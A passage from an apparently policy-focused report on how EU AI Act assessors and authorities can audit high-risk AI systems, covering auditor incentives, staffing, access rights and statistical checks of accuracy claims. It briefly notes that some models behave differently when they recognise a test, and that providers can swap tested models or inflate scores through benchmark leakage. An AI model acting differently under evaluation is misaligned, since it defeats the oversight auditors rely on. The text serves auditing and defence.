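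Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust that is the area's most serious air pollutant. Repeat measurements found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which is hard to explain by faulty equipment. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the system rather than from more honest auditors.

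The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the old system, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. They evidently feared action by the regulator once auditors reported honestly.

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Conditions in Gujarat were also unusually bad. The auditors competed mainly on price, and many charged too little to cover real measurements. A large European testing company has more to lose from being caught misreporting. But judging whether an AI system is accurate enough for its purpose is harder than measuring dust from a chimney, and this probably makes the problem worse, since an assessor who wants to please a client has more room to do so when there is no fixed limit and no agreed method.

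### The breast implants that passed every audit

In the best-known failure of a European notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland missed a fraud by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker whose quality management system it audited. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory several times, but it announced the visits in advance and the staff hid the evidence. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

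Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the company would have uncovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of a notified body.

The Court ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device may not meet the requirements must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and that national law determines when a patient can claim compensation from one.

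Schmitt lost her case in Germany a few months later. In France, where thousands of women had sued, an appeal court in Paris held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Patients with the same implants and the same auditor could therefore have very different chances in court depending on where they sued.

The ruling concerned an older law, which the EU has since tightened. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years. The AI Act gives notified bodies wider powers to test than the old medical law did, but Annex VII requires only periodic audits and does not mention surprise visits. An AI provider could deceive its assessor as PIP did, with much less effort, because it would have no physical materials to hide. It could show the assessor one version of a model and sell another, or describe carefully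 collected training data that it never used. An assessor that looks only at procedures and documents would have no evidence to trigger the duty the Court described.

### Whether reputation is enough

Assessors can reasonably reply that their business depends on their reputation, because customers pay for a certificate that hospitals, insurers and authorities trust. A testing company involved in a scandal in one field can lose work in all the others. Its accreditation body also checks its work regularly. Repeat business can even improve an assessment, since an assessor that has worked with a company for years knows its weak points.

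Some evidence supports this. In a companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo and colleagues found that some of Gujarat's auditors did good work even under the old system. These auditors seemed to earn more, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. European assessors also sometimes act against their own clients. Team-NB's members withdrew 1,090 medical certificates in 2025. The reasons included unresolved faults and poor results in unannounced audits, but also clients closing down or no longer making the product, and Team-NB does not give a figure for each reason.

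The current shortage of assessors also helps keep them independent, because an assessor with plenty of work can afford to lose a difficult client. That protection will weaken as more bodies gain approval and compete for AI work.

But concern for its reputation keeps an assessor honest only if other people can find out when it is wrong. Gujarat's auditors had official approval and hoped for repeat business, but most of their reports on the worst plants were false, because nobody repeated their measurements. A biometric system that makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces may do so for years before anyone notices the pattern. Accreditation does not solve this problem if the accreditor checks only an assessor's methods and not whether its conclusions are true.

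### Changing the incentives

Re-checks deal with this problem most directly. A second team would repeat the tests on a random sample of certified systems and compare its results with those of the notified body. This should be easier for software than for factory emissions, which change from day to day, because the provider can keep an exact copy of the certified version. Medical authorities already have to review a sample of their notified bodies' assessments of technical documentation. Under the AI Act, a notifying authority can demand a notified body's files at any time, but the Act does not require it to repeat any tests. Re-checks would need a team that can test models, which many authorities do not have.

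Random assignment removes assessors' reason to please providers, because providers can no longer choose them. It would also send work to assessors with free capacity. But it works only if several bodies hold the right codes. If only two could assess generative AI in medical devices, each would soon meet the same providers again. Providers also could not choose a faster or more knowledgeable assessor, so good assessors would gain less from their quality.

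The AI Act already applies this idea on a small scale, since the Commission appoints the notified body for systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission could use these few cases to find out whether assessors find more faults when the client doesn't choose them.

Central payment is weaker on its own, because an assessor paid by a fund but chosen by the provider still has to please the provider to get the next job. A fixed fee does stop assessors from competing to offer the cheapest assessment, which was part of the problem in Gujarat. Central payment therefore makes most sense together with random assignment.

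Rotation is easier to introduce. Under medical-device law, a lead auditor should not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. EU law on financial audits goes further and generally requires large listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years. Rotating lead auditors keeps them from becoming too friendly with the manufacturer, but their firm still has a motive to keep the client. A change of firm would weaken that motive, but the new firm would know less about the manufacturer, and the change is hard to require while manufacturers wait more than a year for any assessor.

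Liability makes assessors pay for their mistakes, and the AI Act requires them to carry insurance, so there should be money to compensate victims. After the PIP ruling, however, the outcome depends on national law, and a victim has to prove that the assessor was at fault and that its fault caused the harm. This is difficult for someone with a burst implant, and harder for someone wrongly identified by a camera system, who may never learn that a notified body was involved. If the EU made liability much stricter, insurers might refuse to cover AI assessors, which would worsen the shortage of assessors.

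Authorities may hesitate to withdraw a notified body's approval because this is the most severe sanction and affects every client, including the honest ones. Under the AI Act, certificates that the body issued properly can remain valid for nine months, but only if the provider's national authority confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body takes over responsibility. In Team-NB's survey, two bodies each held more than 1,000 medical certificates, and the others could hardly take over that many at short notice. If AI certificates become as concentrated, closing one of the largest assessors could disrupt too many providers to be practical.

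The codes in Annex XIV offer a way to avoid this problem. An authority that finds poor work on generative AI could remove AIH 0301 from the notified body's approval and let the body continue its work on X-ray images. The threat of this penalty is more credible because the penalty is smaller. But an authority needs proof of poor work before it can remove a code, and it will rarely have that proof without re-checks.

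## Staff, equipment and legal access that the bodies need

A second team repeating a notified body's tests needs a working copy of the AI system, suitable data and permission to use both. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities need the same things for their own checks. The staff and equipment they need depend on how much they do beyond reading the provider's file.

| Task | Skills | Computing power | Test data | Secure facilities | Legal access |
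|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the documentation | Product law, risk management, basic statistics | Office computers | None | Protected file storage | Technical documentation |
| Re-run the provider's tests | Software engineering, statistics | Enough to run the system | The provider's test set | A closed workspace if the data are personal | The system, the test data and the test code |
| Design new tests | Statistics, knowledge of the sector and of how such models fail | The same, for more runs | Independent data | The same | The system, with no limit on the number of inputs |
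| Inspect the data | Data engineering, data protection and discrimination law | Storage and search tools for large data sets | None beyond the data under inspection | A closed workspace, often on the provider's premises | Training, validation and testing data sets |
| Examine the model's internals | Machine-learning research | Enough to run the model and partly retrain it | Inputs chosen to expose faults | The strictest, since a thief could copy the whole product | The model's parameters, usually with the training code |

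Any experienced product assessor can learn to read the documentation, but the other tasks need people who could work as engineers or researchers at an AI company.

Computing power is a small part of the cost of auditing many systems. The chest X-ray software would probably run on a single graphics processor. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so it needs at least two of the 80-gigabyte processors common in data centres. Retraining the whole model with standard methods takes about eight times as much memory. An assessor can rent such machines or work on the provider's.

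Good test data are harder to get. To measure an error rate of around 10% to within two percentage points, an assessor needs about 860 cases, or about 860 per group if it wants to compare groups. Team-NB expects notified bodies to need independent, well-documented data sets for additional tests, as well as access to the manufacturer's data. The European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health records, could supply some of these data sets. But most of its rules on reusing records start to apply only in March 2029, more than seven months after the AI rules for medical devices.

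Checks for bias often need data on traits such as ethnicity or disability, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), lets providers process such data to detect and correct bias. They may not give other parties access to the data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias, if not sooner. An assessor who arrives a year later may therefore find an accuracy figure for each ethnic group but not the records behind it. The permission covers only providers and deployers, so an assessor needs another legal basis to build its own test set from such data.

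### What the law requires and allows

Article 70(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires member states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, and the infrastructure to do their work. Enough of their permanent staff must have expert knowledge of AI, data processing, cybersecurity, privacy, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, and must know the applicable standards and laws. States must review these needs every year, according to activemind.legal. The Act sets no minimum number of staff, so a government can argue that a few people are enough.

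For notified bodies, the European Commission's text of Annex VII sets out three levels of access:

- Under point 4.3, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data sets, where relevant and only as far as its task requires. The provider may grant this access remotely.
- Under point 4.4, it can require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself.
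- Under point 4.5, it gets access to the training and trained models, including the relevant parameters. It must need this access to assess conformity, must first have exhausted all other reasonable means, and must submit a reasoned request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

All three levels also apply to medical devices and other Section A products. The duty in point 4.4 affects staffing most, because a notified body must be able to design and run tests to fulfil it.

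Market surveillance authorities have similar rights. Article 74(12), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, again where relevant and as far as necessary. Article 74(13) gives them access to the source code on a reasoned request, but only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and have already exhausted the checks based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient.

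Source code gives an auditor limited information about a neural network, because it describes how the model is built and trained, while the parameters determine what the model does with a particular CV or X-ray. Article 74(13) does not mention the parameters, although Annex VII does. An authority could argue that its general powers under EU market surveillance law cover them, since those powers include access to technical information and embedded software, but a provider could dispute this. The AI Office has a clearer power, since the July amendment lets it order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them.

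Authorities can also test some systems without asking the provider. EU market surveillance law lets them buy products under a false identity and take them apart, and Article 74(5) of the AI Act lets them do this remotely. A provider that does not know it is dealing with an inspector cannot prepare a special version for the test. Undercover buying works for software that anyone can buy, but not for a face recognition system sold only to police forces.

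These rights help little if the provider built its system on another company's model and knows little about how that company trained it. According to compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *Article 75*, an authority that has made every appropriate effort to get information about a general-purpose model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. Notified bodies cannot make this request, so they depend on the contract between the provider and its supplier.

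### What auditors miss with black-box access

An auditor with black-box access can only put inputs into a system and look at the outputs. An auditor with white-box access can also inspect the system's parameters. Black-box tests can still find a lot. For example, an auditor can directly measure what happens to applicants by sending a hiring tool pairs of CVs that are identical except for a man's or a woman's first name, and counting how often the woman's CV ranks lower.

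But such a test finds only the faults that its inputs trigger. If 3,000 randomly chosen CVs produce no serious error, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about one in 1,000 for CVs like those. Among a million applicants, that could still mean up to 1,000 serious errors. The test gives no assurance about kinds of CV that the auditor didn't think to include.

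Burnat and Davidson cite *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) for the conclusion that auditors of the most advanced systems need the parameters, training data and evaluation logs to test claims about safety and fairness credibly. An auditor with the parameters can calculate which small change to an input would alter the output most, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. They can also study the model separately from the filters around it. The training data may show that the model had already seen the test questions, and the logs may show that the provider ran a test 20 times and reported the best result.

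Burnat and Davidson (2026) found that X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta restrict outside access to their data in ways that block independent checks of what they disclose. An AI company that controls its own interface can limit an auditor in the same way, although these four are online platforms, not providers of high-risk AI. Burnat and Davidson also warn that companies can negotiate which data and measures an audit uses and what the auditor may publish. Even a careful audit may then address a question that the company chose.

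Even with white-box access, researchers still cannot reliably explain why a large model produced a given output, so an auditor may learn less from a week with the parameters than from a week with good test data. Most auditors of hiring, credit and X-ray software will probably find the data sets and logs more useful than the parameters. The parameters matter more when a system accepts almost any request in ordinary language, because no test set can cover every possible request.

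The Act's order of access, with the model last, is easier to defend because a notified body may work for several competitors, and a leak of one company's parameters could destroy much of that company's advantage. However, the assessor must prove that everything else has failed before it can inspect the model, and a provider can dispute that for months. Assessor and provider could avoid some of this delay by agreeing in advance where and how an inspection would take place. Annex VII already entitles the notified body to enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems.

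### How many assessors the work would take

The number of assessors follows from a simple formula:

assessors = assessments per year × person-days per assessment ÷ working days per person

Suppose one country's authorities or notified bodies carry out 300 assessments a year at 25 person-days each. If each assessor has 200 working days a year after weekends, holidays, illness and training, the country needs about 38 assessors. All three inputs are assumptions, and nobody can measure the number of assessments or the time each one takes until the high-risk rules apply.

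| Person-days per assessment | Assessors needed for 300 assessments |
|---|---|
| 12.5 | 19 |
| 25 | 38 |
| 50 | 75 |

Half as many days would roughly cover a document review with a few repeated tests, and twice as many would allow for new tests and a serious inspection of the data.

Medical devices offer a rough check on the allowance of 25 days. The notified bodies in that field have 4,897 full-time posts, or about 980,000 working days a year. Even if they had issued all their roughly 18,000 certificates under the general regulation in a single year, they would have had 54 working days for each. Much of their time goes to other work, such as surveillance and laboratory tests, and a medical assessment covers far more than AI, but the comparison still suggests that 25 days is not generous.

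The formula also leaves out work that builds up over time. If a notified body issues 300 certificates a year and spends five days a year on surveillance of each certified system, it will need another 22 or 23 people after three years. It will also need managers, lawyers and someone to make the final decision on each certificate.

The range of skills required is a bigger problem for a small authority than the workload. If Ireland's 15 supervisory bodies shared the 300 assessments equally, each would do 20 a year and need only two and a half assessors. Those two or three people could hardly have an in-depth understanding of everything listed in Article 70(3). If examining a model's internals took two of the 25 days per assessment, the whole country would need three specialists, and each body would have only a fifth of a full-time job to offer. Good researchers are unlikely to take such a job,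 so small authorities have to share specialists or do without them.

### What the bodies have now

Most published staff figures concern the AI Office. In a European Business Review article from about December 2024, Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who has since criticised enforcement of the AI Act, put its staff at around 85, with only about 30 working on the Act. By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In June 2026 the Commission told Parliament that the Office had over 140, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Forkast put the total at roughly 165 in August 2026.

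These totals overstate the capacity for audits. The European Commission lists lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants among the staff, and one of the Office's six units promotes excellence in AI and robotics. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. In its June reply, the Commission said that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The two sources may have counted the team differently.

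On the assumptions above, 36 people could complete 288 assessments a year if they did nothing else, but their main job is to evaluate general-purpose models. A cybersecurity specialist who can examine a frontier model may not be the right person to judge whether an exam-marking tool is fair to pupils with dyslexia. The staff can now demand documents and access to models, backed by fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

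The EU's AI Office is growing. In November 2025 it planned to hire 53 more people, partly to centralise enforcement, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. At the end of July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was expanding by 38. The Czech site AI Founders reports in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the enforcement team from 36 to 160 by 2030. It expects that a team of 36 will mostly react to complaints.

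Funding posts would solve only part of the staffing problem. Transformer found that advertised salaries were $55,000 to $120,000 and lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Recruits must be EU citizens, and hiring takes so many months that some candidates accept other jobs.

The UK's AI Security Institute has avoided some of these obstacles. In August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It can pay more than the normal civil service rate and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It also started with £100 million, against €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to Center for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. The institute has a slight advantage in this comparison because it has no law to enforce and can spend its time on research and testing. Even so, its hiring is good evidence that a government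 can recruit technical staff if it changes its hiring rules.

Comparable figures for national authorities are hard to find. Member states had to report on their authorities' resources to the Commission by 2 August 2025 and must do so every two years after that, but the Act does not require them to publish the reports. Six states had not appointed an authority by June 2026, so they had no staff to report on. A government that wants the public to trust its inspectors could publish how many of them have tested a model themselves, which would be more informative than a total headcount.

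### Sharing people and laboratories

Lawmakers expected some countries to need help. The European Commission's *Article 84* requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". Under the general market surveillance law, such facilities test products at the request of authorities and develop new methods of analysis. The AI support structures must also give independent technical or scientific advice to the authorities, the Commission and the European AI Board. According to the European Commission's *Recital 152*, their purpose is to reinforce the member states' capacities.

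This would suit the small authorities best, since one laboratory could employ the three specialists whom 15 bodies cannot each hire. The Commission has had a duty to designate such a structure since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 84*, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. The article also does not let notified bodies request advice, so private assessors would have to build or hire their own expertise.

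Some joint laboratories do exist, but their clients are developers. Since 2023 the EU has co-funded testing facilities where companies can try out AI for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. An inspector could use their equipment and sector knowledge. But a laboratory that helped a company improve its X-ray software should not later test the same software for an authority, so the Commission could designate such a facility only if it kept the two kinds of work apart.

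The European Commission has already appointed 60 independent experts to the scientific panel for two-year terms, as it announced on 1 June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the AI Office and national authorities on matters such as evaluation methods and cross-border market surveillance. States may have to pay for their help, at the same rate as the Commission. The panel can tell an authority whether its test of a credit-scoring model makes sense, but its main subject is general-purpose models. Its 60 members also have other jobs and cannot run hundreds of tests a year.

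Authorities can also hire experts for a single case. The July 2026 amendment expressly lets the AI Office appoint independent external experts and auditors. This is quicker than recruiting permanent staff and gives the Office access to people who would not accept a civil service salary. However, the few people who know a certain kind of model well may have a conflict of interest, because they have worked for its developer or hope to. Hired experts can add to a permanent team, but the Office still needs staff of its own who know enough to define the task and recognise a poor answer.

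Joint investigations let national authorities share the work without a new institution. Under Article 74, these authorities and the Commission can propose one when a category of high-risk system presents a serious risk in at least two member states, and the AI Office supports the coordination. If ten countries use the same hiring tool, one good test could cover all ten. But the authorities must already suspect a serious risk, so joint investigations do not help with routine checks.

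If a company does not comply, the AI Office may recover from it the full cost of supervision and enforcement, including staff and technical resources. EU market surveillance law lets member states give their own authorities a similar right.

Recovering costs only from companies that break the rules is fair to the others, but a poor way to fund a permanent team. The authority must pay for the investigation first, gets nothing back if the system is sound, and has a financial reason to find a fault. At the top advertised salary of $120,000, a 25-day assessment costs about $15,000 in salary. The tokens for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in cost as much as the salaries for 27 such assessments, and an authority with a small budget could not risk that sum on a case it might lose.

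A regular levy on providers would give steadier funding. The Commission already charges very large online platforms an annual fee for supervision under the Digital Services Act. A similar fee for high-risk AI could pay for a shared laboratory, with lower rates for small companies so that the fee does not keep them out of the market. The AI Act contains no such levy, so for now the laboratory would have to compete for money from the EU and national budgets.

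## Checking a provider's test results

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose, and the provider must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act specifies no minimum accuracy or test method, and the standards that could supply them are still in draft. If a provider states that its chest X-ray software detects 95% of cases, the assessor therefore has to work out how to check that figure.

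### From legal requirements to checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) maps the Act's requirements to checks that a provider or an assessor can carry out. It groups the Act's duties under eleven headings. Seven come from earlier EU ethics guidelines and include human oversight, robustness and fairness. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The researchers divided the headings into 48 narrower requirements and looked for an established way to check each one, first in standards, guidance and audit manuals, then in research papers where those were too vague.

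The result is a list of 66 checks. The mapping labels each check as a control, which examines a procedure or a document, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. It also records whether the check concerns the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. Two rows bear most directly on the 95% claim:

| Requirement | Check | Type | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2.4: Accuracy and uncertainty | Review whether the model's confidence scores match its performance | Test | Model |
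| R10.4: Performance metrics and validation | Compile evidence on performance, robustness and validation, and trace it to the requirements, the risks and the intended purpose | Test | Final product |

The first check is for calibration, which means that when the software is 80% confident that an X-ray shows disease, it should be right about 80% of the time. Software can meet this condition and still miss disease in too many patients. The second check counts as a test, but an assessor could complete it by collecting the provider's own results. Neither check specifies a pass mark, a minimum number of cases, or who should run the test.

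Buscemi and colleagues are trying out the mapping on a system that the truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. For this system, the second row became a list of results to report, including the detection rate, the speed under heavy data traffic and the robustness to noise. The list again has no target values.

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. The researchers describe the mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and no single accuracy target would suit both a lift door and a loan decision. But 53 of the 66 checks are controls and only 13 are tests, so an assessor who gave each check equal time would spend about four-fifths of it on procedures and documents. The list also includes things the Act does not require, such as an independent ethics committee, and an assessor could not refuse to certify a company for lacking one. The mapping can help an assessor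 notice a forgotten topic, but checking a number requires a more specific procedure. The following five steps go from cheapest to most expensive.

### Step 1: pin down the claim

The assessor first restates the provider's claim so that a test could disprove it. The restated claim needs a metric, a population, a threshold and a model version.

"Detects 95% of cases" probably refers to sensitivity, the share of X-rays with the disease that the software flags. Accuracy is the share of all X-rays that the software classifies correctly. If 5% of the X-rays show the disease, software that never flags any X-ray is 95% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero.

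The figure also depends on what counts as a case. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial tools, using CT scans to establish what was wrong with each patient. The scans confirmed 3,573 abnormalities, but radiologists could see only 1,981 of them on the matching X-rays. A tool that found 95% of the visible abnormalities and none of the others would have a sensitivity of 95% if only visible abnormalities count as cases, but 53% if all the confirmed ones do.

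Results can also differ widely between diseases. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* reports an outside test of several X-ray models on 1,092 images. Sensitivity ranged from 55% for atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, to 100% for pneumothorax, in which air collects around the lung. A provider with such results could truthfully advertise either figure.

The software gives each X-ray a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more disease but also causes more false alarms, so almost any provider can reach a sensitivity of 95% if false alarms aren't counted. In the same outside test, one model had a sensitivity of 95% for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, but it also flagged 30% of the X-rays without consolidation.

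A complete claim might be that version 3.2, at its factory threshold, flags 95% of adult chest X-rays on which two radiologists agree that they see pneumonia, and at most 10% of other adult chest X-rays. If the provider cannot specify all these details, or gives different ones in its advertising and its technical documentation, the claim fails before any testing.

### Step 2: confirm that the tested model is the one on sale

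For software that customers install, the assessor can compare the hashes of the tested version and the version on sale. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file, and changing a single parameter of the model changes the hash. The comparison should include the threshold and the code that prepares each image, because changing either can alter the results. If the hashes match, the provider tested the software it sells. A mismatch may only mean that the provider has released an update, but the score then applies to the older version.

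The comparison is harder when customers reach the model over the internet and the assessor cannot see the file. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists four things the provider may be running instead of the advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version, a fine-tuned version or another model altogether. Compression stores the parameters less precisely, which saves money but can reduce accuracy.

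An assessor with a reference copy of the model can send the same inputs to the copy and to the provider's service, then test statistically whether the answers could come from the same model. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that current tests of this kind compare the service with the claimed model in a single configuration, so a harmless change by an honest provider can look like a swapped model. A failed comparison is therefore a reason to ask the provider for an explanation, not proof of fraud.

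Such differences can affect even well-known results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between the answers of two anonymous models. They found no guarantee that the ranked version of a model was the one its developer offered to the public.

### Step 3: read the test design

The assessor next reviews how the provider chose the test cases, who labelled them, when the provider set the threshold and how many versions it tried. The aim is to determine whether the score would support the claim, assuming it was calculated correctly.

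One sign of failure is that X-rays of the same patient appear in both the training and test data, because the software may then recognise the patient's ribs or pacemaker. Other signs are that the provider chose the threshold after seeing the test results or left out difficult cases. Suppose the software finds 182 of 200 cases, or 91%. If the provider drops nine of the 18 missed X-rays as too blurry, the result becomes 182 of 191, or 95%. Some X-rays really are too blurry to use, so the assessor has to ask whether the provider excluded them before or after seeing the software's output, and whether hospitals will exclude them too.

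### Step 4: re-run a sample

The assessor picks some of the provider's test cases at random, runs the software on them and compares each answer with the provider's records. If the answers match the records, the provider probably ran the test it described and counted the results correctly. A fairly small sample is enough to catch widespread errors. If 5% of the records were wrong, a random sample of 60 would include at least one wrong record about 95% of the time.

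X-ray software should normally give the same answer each time, but a language model may not, so the assessor needs to run each question several times and compare the averages. The assessor should also consider asking a radiologist to relabel part of the sample without seeing the provider's labels or the software's answers, since even a perfect re-run reproduces any mistake in the labels.

A provider can fail this step simply because its test code does not run or because it can no longer find the test cases. The score may still be correct, but the provider then has no evidence for it.

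### Step 5: test on data the provider has never seen

Repeating a badly designed test gives the same misleading score. The strongest check is a new test, with cases from hospitals that supplied none of the provider's data. The provider should give the assessor a hash of the final software before the assessor reveals the cases, so that the provider cannot adjust the software to fit them. If the provider sees the cases afterwards, the assessor needs new ones for the next test.

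Suppose the assessor collects 200 new X-rays with the disease and the software detects 182 of them, or 91%. This is below 95%, but another 200 patients would have given a slightly different result. A confidence interval shows how much of the gap could be chance. The Wilson interval suits results that are either right or wrong:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of cases detected, n is the number of cases with the disease, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. An interval calculated this way contains the true rate in about 95 out of 100 tests. With p = 0.91 and n = 200, the interval is centred on 90.2% with a margin of 4.0 points, so it runs from about 86% to 94%. The claimed 95% lies outside it, so the claim fails.

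The assessor then looks at the 50 cases from patients over 80. The software detected 45 of them, or 90%, which is worse than the overall result. With so few cases, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. This includes 95%, so the test results don't rule out the claim for this group. They hardly support it either, since the software could be missing one in five of these patients.

| Cases with the disease | Detected | 95% Wilson interval | Can the test refute a claim of 95%? |
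|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 182 (91%) | 86% to 94% | Yes |
| 50 | 45 (90%) | 79% to 96% | No |

The textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is simpler but unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that detects 88% of 30 cases. The textbook interval runs from 76% to almost 100%, and the Wilson interval from 72% to just under 96%, so a claimed rate of 97% would fall within the textbook interval but outside the Wilson interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the textbook method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results.

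### How many cases are enough

A small test favours the provider if the assessor accepts every claim that the test doesn't refute. If the software's true sensitivity were 90%, a test with 50 cases would refute the 95% claim only about 38% of the time, and a test with 200 cases about 79% of the time. A provider can therefore make a false claim about elderly patients harder to refute by supplying few cases from them.

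The opposite rule, accepting the claim only if the whole interval is at or above 95%, is much harder for the provider to meet. With 200 cases, the software would have to detect at least 197. With 50 cases it could not pass, because even a perfect score gives a lower limit of 93%. The smallest test it could pass has 73 cases, and it would have to detect all of them. The assessor should choose between these rules before the test, preferably according to how much harm a missed case would do.

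The test must include enough patients from the smallest group that the claim covers. Only patients with the disease count towards sensitivity. If 5% of X-rays show the disease, an assessor who collects X-rays as they arrive needs about 4,000 to find 200 cases. The assessor can save time by searching hospital records for positive cases, as long as the search does not favour the obvious ones. An assessor who checks 20 subgroups should expect an occasional failure by chance, and should retest a failing group on new cases before refusing a certificate.

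A failed claim does not necessarily keep the software off the market. If detecting 91% of cases is good enough for the software's purpose, the provider can correct the figure in its instructions. A hospital that planned its staffing around 95% still needs that correction.

### How a correct score can mislead

A correctly calculated score can still be misleading, for example when the model saw the test questions during training. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large collections of text used to train language models. In one of them, it found 27.7% of the questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for AI models.

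*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found more direct evidence by letting four public models keep writing after they had answered a test question. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, although none of them was in its input. This happened for 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, the model's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of these questions without having seen them.

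*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by deliberately training a small model on questions from six tests together with ordinary material. Its average score was 10.8 points higher than that of the same model trained only on ordinary material.

*Test of Time* (2025) describes two common ways for outsiders to look for leaks. They can rewrite the questions and see whether the score falls, or compare scores on questions published before and after the model's training ended. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, small changes to 89 programming tasks reduced the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0% and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. But the changed tasks may have been harder, so a drop alone doesn't prove a leak. According to a review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026),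 no detection method is consistently reliable. An assessor should therefore not accept a clean result from one of these methods in place of new data. The same applies to X-ray software that its provider tested on a public image collection, since the provider could have trained on those images too.

Selective reporting can inflate a score without any leak. Suppose software truly detects 90% of cases, and the provider tests it on ten separate sets of 200. The best of the ten results will typically be about 93% by luck alone. If the provider reports only that result, the file overstates the software's accuracy even though every number in it is correct. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The site's rules let some developers choose which scores to publish. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in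 the same ranking, but they disclosed this.

People outside the company cannot subtract the effect, because it depends on how many versions there were and how much they differed. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 similar versions can inflate the best score as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would, depending on how similar they are. They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another public ranking and found that in 391 pairs the gap was too small to show that the higher model was better, even assuming no hidden selection. An assessor can avoid much of this guesswork by asking for the complete log of test runs.

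Unrepresentative data have a similar effect. If software detects 98% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones, its sensitivity is 95% on a test set where five-sixths of the cases are severe, but 89% in a clinic where half are. The assessor can check for this by comparing the test cases with the patients the software is meant for, on characteristics such as age, disease severity and the scanner used.

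Some models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good score may not predict what they do in ordinary use.

### Proving that a stated model produced a stated score

It is difficult to compare versions and re-run tests when the provider will not hand over the model and the assessor will not reveal the test data. Cryptography can help. The simplest tool is a commitment, in which the provider publishes a hash of the model before the test. If the provider later replaces the model, the new model's hash will not match the published one. But a commitment is not evidence that anyone ran the test.

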